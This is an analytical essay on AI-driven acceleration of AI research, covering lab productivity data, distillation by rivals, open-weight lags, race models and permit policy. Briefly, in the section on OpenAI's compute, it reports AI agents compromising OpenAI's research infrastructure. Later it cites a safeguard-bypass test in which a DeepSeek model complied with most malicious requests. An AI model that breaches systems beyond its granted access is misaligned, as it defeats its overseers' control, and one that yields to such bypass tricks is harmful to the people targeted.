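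The polls may still indicate the trend. Anthropic's researchers put their median gain at 2 times with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Todd, and the average in a later poll was 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. If people exaggerate by about the same factor each time, a rise from 2 to 4 to 12 within a year would mean a large real increase. But the polls were informal and may have attracted the heaviest users of AI. Greenblatt thought the true gain behind the fourfold figure was about 1.6 times, a much larger correction than the trial's results would suggest.

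### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI has mostly measured how its researchers use AI agents and how often the agents succeed. Its first report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), compared the agents' total running time with the researchers' working hours. Before June, the agents ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An hour of running time is not worth an hour of a researcher's time, though, because an agent may spend it pursuing a bad idea or waiting for a program to finish.

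In its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

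A rough calculation shows how much these success rates could matter. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends 20 minutes explaining it and checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. With a success rate of 23%, the task takes the researcher 2.6 hours on average, about 1.1 times as fast as working alone. At 46% it takes just under 2 hours, or 1.5 times as fast. At 79% the researcher is about three times as fast, but at 25% barely 1.2 times. The same agent could therefore greatly speed up one researcher's work and hardly change another's. In practice a researcher can often correct an agent partway instead of starting again, so a failure may take up less time than this calculation assumes. In the September report, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

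These success rates have weaknesses too. For the September report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The improvement is larger than it looks if they gave agents harder tasks in October than in March, but smaller if they had learned to avoid the kinds of task at which agents fail.

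OpenAI also has evidence about what people do with the time they save. The number of experiments per active researcher in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but its compute had also grown a lot, which would allow more experiments anyway. Researchers asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding regular help sessions because so few people came. OpenAI found that the agents' output grew in every category of work, especially technical help and monitoring, though high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. The company concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it expected overall progress to rise less than these measures because of bottlenecks.

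A security incident at OpenAI gave some idea of how scarce compute is there. In July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it then restricted work on its Astra models. After a further restriction on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if AI has made experiments easier to prepare than to run. But they may have had a long queue before AI agents arrived, so this doesn't show that AI created the shortage.

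### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) describes an internal capability index that rose steadily, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

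A month later, however, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International (November 2026). He may have been referring to newer models than the October figures covered. He also may not have meant that progress had sped up, since AI can be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before.

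AI could be helping a developer even if the developer's index keeps rising in the same straight line. Good ideas get harder to find, so a developer needs more and more research effort just to keep its pace. It used to get this extra effort by adding staff and chips, and it might now get part of it from AI. In that case, its index would rise more slowly without AI. Google's October finding is therefore good evidence that AI had not pushed the company above its old trend, but weak evidence about whether AI was helping.

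### Do the companies' findings conflict?

OpenAI's task success rates could double without its models improving any faster if experiments or human decisions hold research back. The success rates are therefore compatible with either a doubled or a steady pace of improvement. Code output is an even less direct measure of progress. Kwa inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code only that its researchers had become more than twice as productive.

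The results from Anthropic and Google are harder to reconcile, since both come from indices of model capability. The companies may differ, perhaps because Anthropic gave its researchers better tools or reorganised their work around AI sooner. But the indices use different benchmarks, and each company compared its recent progress with its own past. A developer that had already sped up by 2025 would look steady in 2026, while one that had been slow would appear to accelerate even if it was only matching the others' pace.

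Progress across the industry had sped up well before AI agents could do much research. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that models can complete has doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months in METR's original estimate. That is a tenfold rise each year instead of a little over threefold. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated when reasoning models arrived, which fits the same timing. A further speed-up would be hard to detect with METR's measure, because by early 2026 the best models could already complete nearly all of its tasks.

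### Other explanations for Anthropic's faster pace

A single large model could account for some of the rise. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, appeared to bring six months of progress on the company's index in two months. Todd noted that it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. A developer can't make its models five times larger every few months, so this would be a one-off gain. AI help probably didn't cause the jump. Even if it had made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, as Greenblatt thought, Todd estimates that overall progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast.

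The main evidence against a single jump is that the models after Mythos continued along a steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to allow for both effects and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. This is an informal analysis of a handful of models by a pseudonymous commenter, and other lines would fit too. Still, it suggests that the jump may explain a good part of the measured 1.9, with a real increase in pace explaining the rest.

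Compute is a stronger alternative explanation for the acceleration than METR's conclusion might suggest. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since they can prepare more experiments. He uses Greenblatt's rule, which weights labour at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45. Tripling effective labour alone, through AI, makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling research compute as well makes it 3 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

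Whether to subtract the extra compute depends on the question being asked. AI was indirectly responsible for the acceleration that came from the added chips if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive, but not if the company would have added them anyway. Either way, the chips were necessary, so an AI system of the same quality would have sped up research less at a company that couldn't get them.

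In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation, which doesn't require any help from AI. They point out that the industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models and at the same time as the first reasoning models appeared. Nobody credits AI agents with that speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast, in both the public index and Anthropic's own. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

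A late boost from reinforcement learning would help explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since the industry as a whole had already sped up during the baseline period. It also agrees with METR's view that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that is not an argument for AI help, because OpenAI's also lasted without much help from agents. METR may have a good answer in the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but from the public evidence alone, reinforcement learning seems to explain the start of Anthropic's acceleration about as well as AI help does. Later data should distinguish the two, because reinforcement learning would have raised the pace once, whereas AI help should keep raising it as the models get better.

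The choice of benchmarks could also exaggerate the rise. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, and Anthropic's models have improved quickly on those tasks. METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate is lower with all developers' models. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Anthropic's models are also close to the top score on more and more of the benchmarks, so fewer questions distinguish the newest ones. But the change of pace also appears in the public index, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks can't have created all of it.

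Benchmark scores may also overstate how useful AI is in practice. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects reviewed AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and they would have rejected about half of it. This gap doesn't by itself affect the estimated acceleration, because usefulness could be growing as fast as scores. It would affect the estimate if developers had concentrated on what the tests can check and other qualities of good research had improved more slowly.

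### From acceleration to a progress multiplier

Even if METR is right about everything, AI has not doubled Anthropic's pace. METR compared the company's pace with its own past, and it attributes about a fifth of the increase to other causes. A progress multiplier instead compares today's pace with what it would be today without AI. If *a* is the current pace relative to the past and *s* is AI's share of the increase, then

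progress multiplier = a / (1 + (1 − s) × (a − 1)).

With METR's central figures, *a* is 2 and *s* is 0.8. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so the multiplier is 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The table shows the multiplier for other values. The 50% column is close to the upper limit of Tadepalli's estimate.

| Pace relative to the past | Multiplier if AI caused 50% of the increase | Multiplier if AI caused 80% |
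|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |

These multipliers are probably a little too low, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI during the baseline period. But if nostalgebraist's explanation is largely right, AI's share could be well under 50% and the multiplier not far above 1.

Over a year, a multiplier of 1.67 adds about eight months of progress, and one of 1.17 adds about two. The public evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth, but some speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026 seems very likely. METR's estimate was above 1 in every analysis it tried, and its staff, who had seen the redacted evidence, thought AI was the main cause.

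## Does releasing a model make other developers faster?

The speed-ups measured so far come from companies using their own models. A released model can also speed up other companies, but most of the evidence is about followers catching up with the leader. Catching up faster doesn't change when anyone first reaches the next capability, unless the follower overtakes the leader or pushes it to hurry.

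### Showing that a method works

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November, Alibaba followed about a week later, and Google in December. DeepSeek published its full R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. At least four other developers had a reasoning model out within five and a half months of o1-preview. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the frontier at its release, which is exactly the time since o1-preview came out.

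A release can save other developers time by showing them which ideas to pursue. Suppose a laboratory has five promising ideas, of which one works, and each takes two months to test. Trying them one after another takes six months on average. If a rival's product reveals which idea works, the laboratory needs only two months. OpenAI kept the details of how it trained o1 secret and hid most of the model's reasoning, but it announced that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that longer training and longer thinking both improved its answers.

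The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it, because DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model at about the same time anyway. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. R1 took only four months to match o1-preview, so reasoning may have been unusually easy to imitate, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and had therefore already done most of the work.

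A developer that knows a method works can still take months to release a competitive model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within two weeks of o1's announcement, yet Anthropic took over five months to release a model that used it. Even a follower that understood everything immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. The same essay describes a small academic team that came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. On one accuracy measure, the copy scored about 80%, compared with 90% for the original.

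### Copying a model through its outputs

Developers routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities the stronger model assigns to every possible next word, but rivals who use a public service usually see only the finished text.

The documented scale of distillation has grown quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Internazionale reports that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba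 alone more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Ruberry reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

The companies made these counts themselves and have commercial reasons to complain. The US government has since backed them. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese firms and call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. The agencies assert that it makes development "significantly shorter", but their summary gives no figure. They also list a dozen US models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because most of these, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. The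 list may cover later versions of DeepSeek's models. It does not include o1, so it doesn't explain how DeepSeek matched o1 so soon.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to establish how much distillation contributed to a model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no good evidence for the US accusation, and some of them credited Moonshot's own innovations. The agencies later stated that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 had been public for at most about six weeks when Shen's article appeared. That was enough time to use its answers in the last stages of training, but K3's basic abilities must have come from elsewhere.

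The best estimates of how much a rival could gain are in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which describes its own evidence as patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba, the smaller models reached a given score on a science test with several times less computation in their main training, and on a mathematics test with at least a hundred times less. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, but smaller than the tenfold gap in compute between frontier companies and many Chinese ones. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word) were enough for the R1 experiment. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens at 10,000 per exchange, a rough figure that Epoch AI takes from elsewhere and applies to MiniMax.

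A threefold saving in compute could let a follower reach a given capability up to 11 months sooner. This assumes that the follower is held back only by chips and that its stock grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, which would triple it in about 11 months. The real gain is probably smaller, because developers also need large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings, and distilled models may have less knowledge than their benchmark scores suggest.

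Rivals seem to value new releases. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a US think tank on technology competition, repeats a report that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. This is better evidence for a causal link than the dates of competing products, because it ties a rival's behaviour to one release, but it doesn't show how much sooner MiniMax's next model arrived. SCSP warns that benchmarks cannot separate a company's own progress from what it gained by distillation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up came before any documented distillation.

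### Open weights and published methods

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier gives some idea of how long a capability stays exclusive. Raschka measures it by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks and counting the days since a public proprietary model first reached that score. The gap was 64 days on 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 3 December it was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A figure taken on release day therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are on average.

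The estimated lag of open-weight models also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. On cyberattack skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. This is about twice the lag on public benchmarks, which suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to the public tests.

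| What the comparison uses | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka's index, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Cyberattack skills, AISI | 4–7 months |
| Cyberattack skills, Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

All of these compare open-weight models with proprietary models that outsiders could use. If a developer had a stronger model in-house, the true lag was longer.

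The figures give regulators a rough idea of when a capability becomes available to everyone with enough chips, including people who want to remove the model's safeguards, but they don't measure how much open weights speed anyone up. A frontier developer gains little from using a model several months behind its own as a research assistant. Smaller developers can gain much more. They can change the model, continue its training, or distil it using its full output probabilities, and its maker cannot cut off their access.

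Published methods are more likely than open weights to help the leading developers, because the companies with the most chips can copy an efficient method from a rival with fewer. Epoch AI observes that large laboratories still follow the academic literature, and that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. DeepSeek published several of the methods that let it do well with few chips. OpenAI or Google may have gained more from them than DeepSeek did, but nobody has measured this.

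### Using a rival's model for research

A developer can use a rival's model to write code and run experiments without copying the model. The three US agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to generate, analyse and refine its internal software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls on chips and model access, says Chinese laboratories more generally use US models to speed up their own research.

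This help starts as soon as the rival gets access, whereas distillation requires another round of training. It could also be about as large as the help the model's own developer gets. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute, if AI makes researchers 1.6 times as productive, research goes about 1.3 times as fast, whether they work for the developer or a rival. But developers that are behind have fewer chips for the extra experiments. The model's own developer also gets it earlier, often by months, and can run more copies.

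There is good evidence that the practice occurs, but hardly any on its size. No outside firm has published figures like those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a firm that broke a rival's terms of use is unlikely to publish any. The effect of one release also depends on which other models the firm could have used instead. In mid-April 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within two points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The same access would let a developer hire an outside firm to do its research, and a rule that covers only the developer's own staff would not apply to that work.

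### Revenue and investment

A developer's revenue, which pays for its next chips, can grow very quickly. Todd calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew in the first three months of 2026 at a rate that would multiply it by 81 over a year. He thought the company could not sustain this rate, partly because there was not enough compute to serve so many customers.

That shortage limits how far extra money can speed up AI progress. The price of renting compute had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose 30% in four months in early 2026. When chips are scarce, a company with more revenue gets them partly by outbidding others. If a successful release lets a developer buy 20% more research compute, then under Greenblatt's rule its research goes about 9% faster, a gain of roughly one month over a year. If the chips come from an equally large rival, that rival's research slows by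 about 10%, so the leader pulls ahead but the two companies together make no more progress than before. Higher prices also encourage manufacturers to build more chip factories, but those take years to build.

The case that releases speed up development by helping to pay for compute is strongest over the longer term. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and it considers compute the main factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Companies could hardly sustain that spending without ever selling their models. But it is hard to estimate how much of the spending depends on any one release, because investors also fund companies based on what they expect them to build, and Google can pay for its chips with advertising revenue.

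### Rivalry

A release can also make competitors hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if teams don't mind who wins, and 1 if losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

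Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only if it lowers its own precautions to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. That would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ, against (1 − *e*)*s* for letting the leader win. It holds back as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that the leader can afford precautions up to

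s = Δ / e,

with a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the second team halves the lead by copying, the chance rises to 85%. In this model, everything that helps followers catch up also makes the leader less careful.

The model also has a surprising result about information, which the table illustrates for two teams with *e* = 1. In the middle column, capabilities range from 0 to 1, so a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping all precautions. In the last column, they range from 0 to 4, so skill matters more.

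| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Chance of disaster, capabilities from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 23% |

Teams that don't know how close the race is take more care, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. Once they know it is close, they cut corners. A public release gives competitors this information.

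However, the model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race with one prize, each team chooses its precautions once, and a disaster harms everyone equally. In reality, AI companies release product after product, share the market, and can lose customers or face lawsuits if their AI does harm. The model also leaves out calendar time, so it predicts less testing but not how much sooner anything arrives.

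Later work has mostly changed these assumptions rather than tested the model on AI companies. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han and colleagues modelled teams that choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds and copy successful strategies. When the prize was close, teams that ignored safety tended to win unless the risk to themselves was very high. When it was far off, careful work often did better, though under some conditions society gained from more risk-taking. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein tested the basic mechanism with real data from structural biology. They found that scientists finished the most promising projects, which attract the most competition, sooner and with lower-quality results. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Competition can therefore lead people to spend less time on careful work, though a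 poor protein model does its makers far less harm than a dangerous AI system could.

For AI itself, the evidence is mostly statements and release dates. Anthropic warns in *2028* that a close race with China would push companies to release models faster and with less testing, though it does so while arguing for policies that would hold back its competitors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day, 5 February 2026. The timing suggests rivalry, though launches are frequent enough that some will coincide by chance. An earlier launch also doesn't necessarily mean the technology was developed sooner. If a company cuts a month of testing from a finished model, customers and competitors get it a month earlier, but its own researchers may already have been using it.

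### Public release, limited release and internal use

The form of release determines which of these routes stay open.

| Route | Open weights | Public paid service | Selected partners | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a method works | Yes, often in detail | Yes | Yes, if announced | Only through leaks or departing staff |
| Distillation | Yes, and nobody can stop it | Yes, despite efforts to block it | Difficult | No |
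| Research by other firms | Anyone with enough chips | Customers | Partners | No |
| Revenue for chips | Little | Most | Some | None directly |
| Pressure on rivals | Strong | Strong | Strong, if announced | Weak while secret |
| The developer's own research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic chose the third form in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws. This made the model much harder to distil but did little to reduce the pressure on rivals, because Anthropic also announced what Mythos could do. In *2028*, Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the news to facing a "fully automatic Gatling gun" while still sharpening swords.

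Mythos's limited release is a poor test of whether restricting access keeps followers further behind, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5, which made a comparable jump in cyberattack skills, from the same month. Followers who couldn't query Mythos could query GPT-5.5 instead. Open-weight models do lag more in cyberattack skills, where Mythos made its largest advance, than on general benchmarks. But AISI found an even longer lag of six to ten months among earlier open-weight models, so the gap has been narrowing.

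Keeping a model entirely in-house blocks most of the help to other developers, but the developer's own researchers can still use it. Their work may even go faster at first, because the developer could give them the many chips that a public service would need to answer customers' questions. If this added 20% to its research compute, its research would go about 9% faster, the same gain as in the revenue example, until the lost income began to limit how many new chips it could buy. An agency that refused a release permit over concerns about acceleration, but left internal use alone, would therefore mainly slow down the applicant's competitors, and for a while it could speed up the applicant.

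## How much of the speed-up would happen without the applicant?

If an agency refuses a permit, other developers can still work towards the same capability. To find out how much the applicant speeds up AI progress, the agency has to estimate when the others would reach that capability without the applicant.

### An example with three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C will reach a new capability in months 12, 14 and 15. If the agency refuses A's application and A stops work, B will be the first to reach the capability, in month 14. The refusal delays the capability by two months, which is A's lead over B, regardless of how impressive A's system is.

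This assumes that B and C carry on as before. If they had been learning from A's releases, they might not arrive until months 16 and 17, and the delay would be four months. But A's computing power might pass to B, which could then arrive in month 13, a delay of only one month.

Refusing B or C alone delays nothing, because A still reaches the capability in month 12. But refusing all three could delay it by 12 months, because the next developer, D, is abroad and needs until month 24 (last row of the table).

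| What the agency does | First to arrive | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Permits everyone | A, month 12 | none |
| Refuses A, with no effect on B and C | B, month 14 | 2 months |
| Refuses A, from which B and C had been learning | B, month 16 | 4 months |
| Refuses A, whose computing power passes to B | B, month 13 | 1 month |
| Refuses only B, or only C | A, month 12 | none |
| Refuses A, B and C | D, month 24 | 12 months |

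If the agency assessed each application separately, it would find that A brings the capability forward by two months and that B and C contribute nothing. Yet together the three bring it forward by a year. The Shapley value, which economists use to divide a joint effect, averages what each developer adds over every order in which the three could have joined the industry. It assigns 5.5 months to A, 3.5 to B and 3 to C. Those numbers may be a fair way to divide responsibility, but they don't predict the effect of a single refusal, since refusing only C would still delay nothing.

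B's expected speed-up is slightly more than zero because A might fail. If A has a 20% chance of failing, B's work has a 20% chance of bringing the capability forward from month 15 to month 14, an average speed-up of about six days.

Refusing a permit achieves less when the industry is moving faster. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 12 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, so the two-point gap between the leading companies' public models in April 2026 equalled less than two months of progress. If the pace doubled, the same gap would equal less than one month. Regulators reviewing permits case by case could therefore find that any one permit has almost no effect just when progress is fastest.

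The answer also depends on why the agency refuses A. If it refuses A for poor security, it can still permit B, and the delay is about two months. If it refuses A because the capability itself is too dangerous, it will have the same reason to refuse B and C when they apply. It should then compare permitting all three with refusing all three, a difference of twelve months.

### The case for staying at the frontier

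Some developers who worry about AI's dangers use similar reasoning to justify building it. They argue that if others would build it anyway, a careful developer that drops out delays it only a little and leaves less careful people in the lead. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

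In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei added that a leading company can raise the standards of the whole industry, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of his competitors' motives, but companies do compete hard for researchers, so the mechanism is plausible.

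Amodei also acknowledges a drawback of leading. It gives Anthropic more influence, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This weakens the claim that others would get there anyway, because that claim treats their arrival dates as fixed. In the example, B and C arrive in months 14 and 15 partly because A is ahead of them. If A stopped, they would arrive in months 16 and 17, so A would be wrong to call the earlier dates inevitable.

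It is also unclear how far ahead a company must be to raise standards. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and draws others into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because even the best current safety practices are far from adequate, and a company could promote them from second or joint first place. In the example, A could wait and reach the capability at the same time as B, which would delay it by at least two months. A would still have a frontier model to attract staff and customers, but it would lose revenue and might misjudge B's progress and fall behind.

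Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that no particular AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable to build. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks commercial ambition outweighs it, since Anthropic is winning the race and has not delayed its share sale. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. An agency need not settle this dispute about motives, but it should expect every applicant to say that its rivals are close behind.

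In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith compared the AI landscape with and without Anthropic shortly before he joined the company. He thought the world would be worse without Anthropic because he believed the good it could do outweighed its part in speeding up AI and intensifying the race, though he was less sure than he would have liked. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers the whole company, and a company that does more good than harm overall can still apply to build a system that the world would be better off getting later.

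The argument for staying at the frontier also assumes that rivals will rush whatever the careful developer does. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could build superintelligence, with a risk of human extinction of 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, getting there first lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, but if it is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country may therefore do best by copying the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by rushing whatever the other did. If AI development is a stag hunt, "they would build it anyway" could be true only because both sides believe it. But Carlsmith notes that a country whose leaders don't believe in the risk might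 rush regardless.

The argument is much stronger for a developer than for an agency. A developer can't make its rivals wait, so if it holds back alone, it can gain only as much time as its lead before it falls behind. An agency can refuse B and C as well, though not D.

### Would the work move abroad?

If a US agency refused a permit to one US company, the next company to make the same advance would probably also be American. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best US models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A single refusal therefore carries little risk of giving China the lead, unless all the US companies are waiting for permits at once. The risk is much larger if the agency refuses every company.

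How long a foreign developer would need to catch up depends mainly on chips and algorithms. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stops completely, a developer with a share *f* of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms draws level after

halving time × log₂(1/f).

With a tenth of the compute, this takes about 27 months, and with a hundredth, about 53. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the 27 months could be anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

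The actual delay could be shorter. Chinese companies seem to be only months behind despite having far fewer chips, and they could keep buying chips and copying what US companies had already released. But once they caught up, they would have nothing new to copy. Carlsmith also expects algorithms to improve more slowly if the leaders stop contributing, unless AI takes over enough of the research to make up for it.

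A shortage of chips also limits how much work could move to China. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has a reason to stress how well they work. It also says Chinese developers get more chips through loopholes. Still, if a company were refused a permit, the controls would make it hard for its chips to end up in China, and the chips would more likely go to its US competitors. The company could also move its research to a country that requires no permit, but it would have to find data centres there, and the agency could still require a permit before the company sold the resulting model at home.

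If Chinese developers took the lead, they might be less careful. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for US models. Anthropic also points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

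Other writers doubt that a Chinese lead would matter so much, or that racing is the right response. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries which drop safety rules to win a race create a danger they all share. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits and neglect the alternatives.

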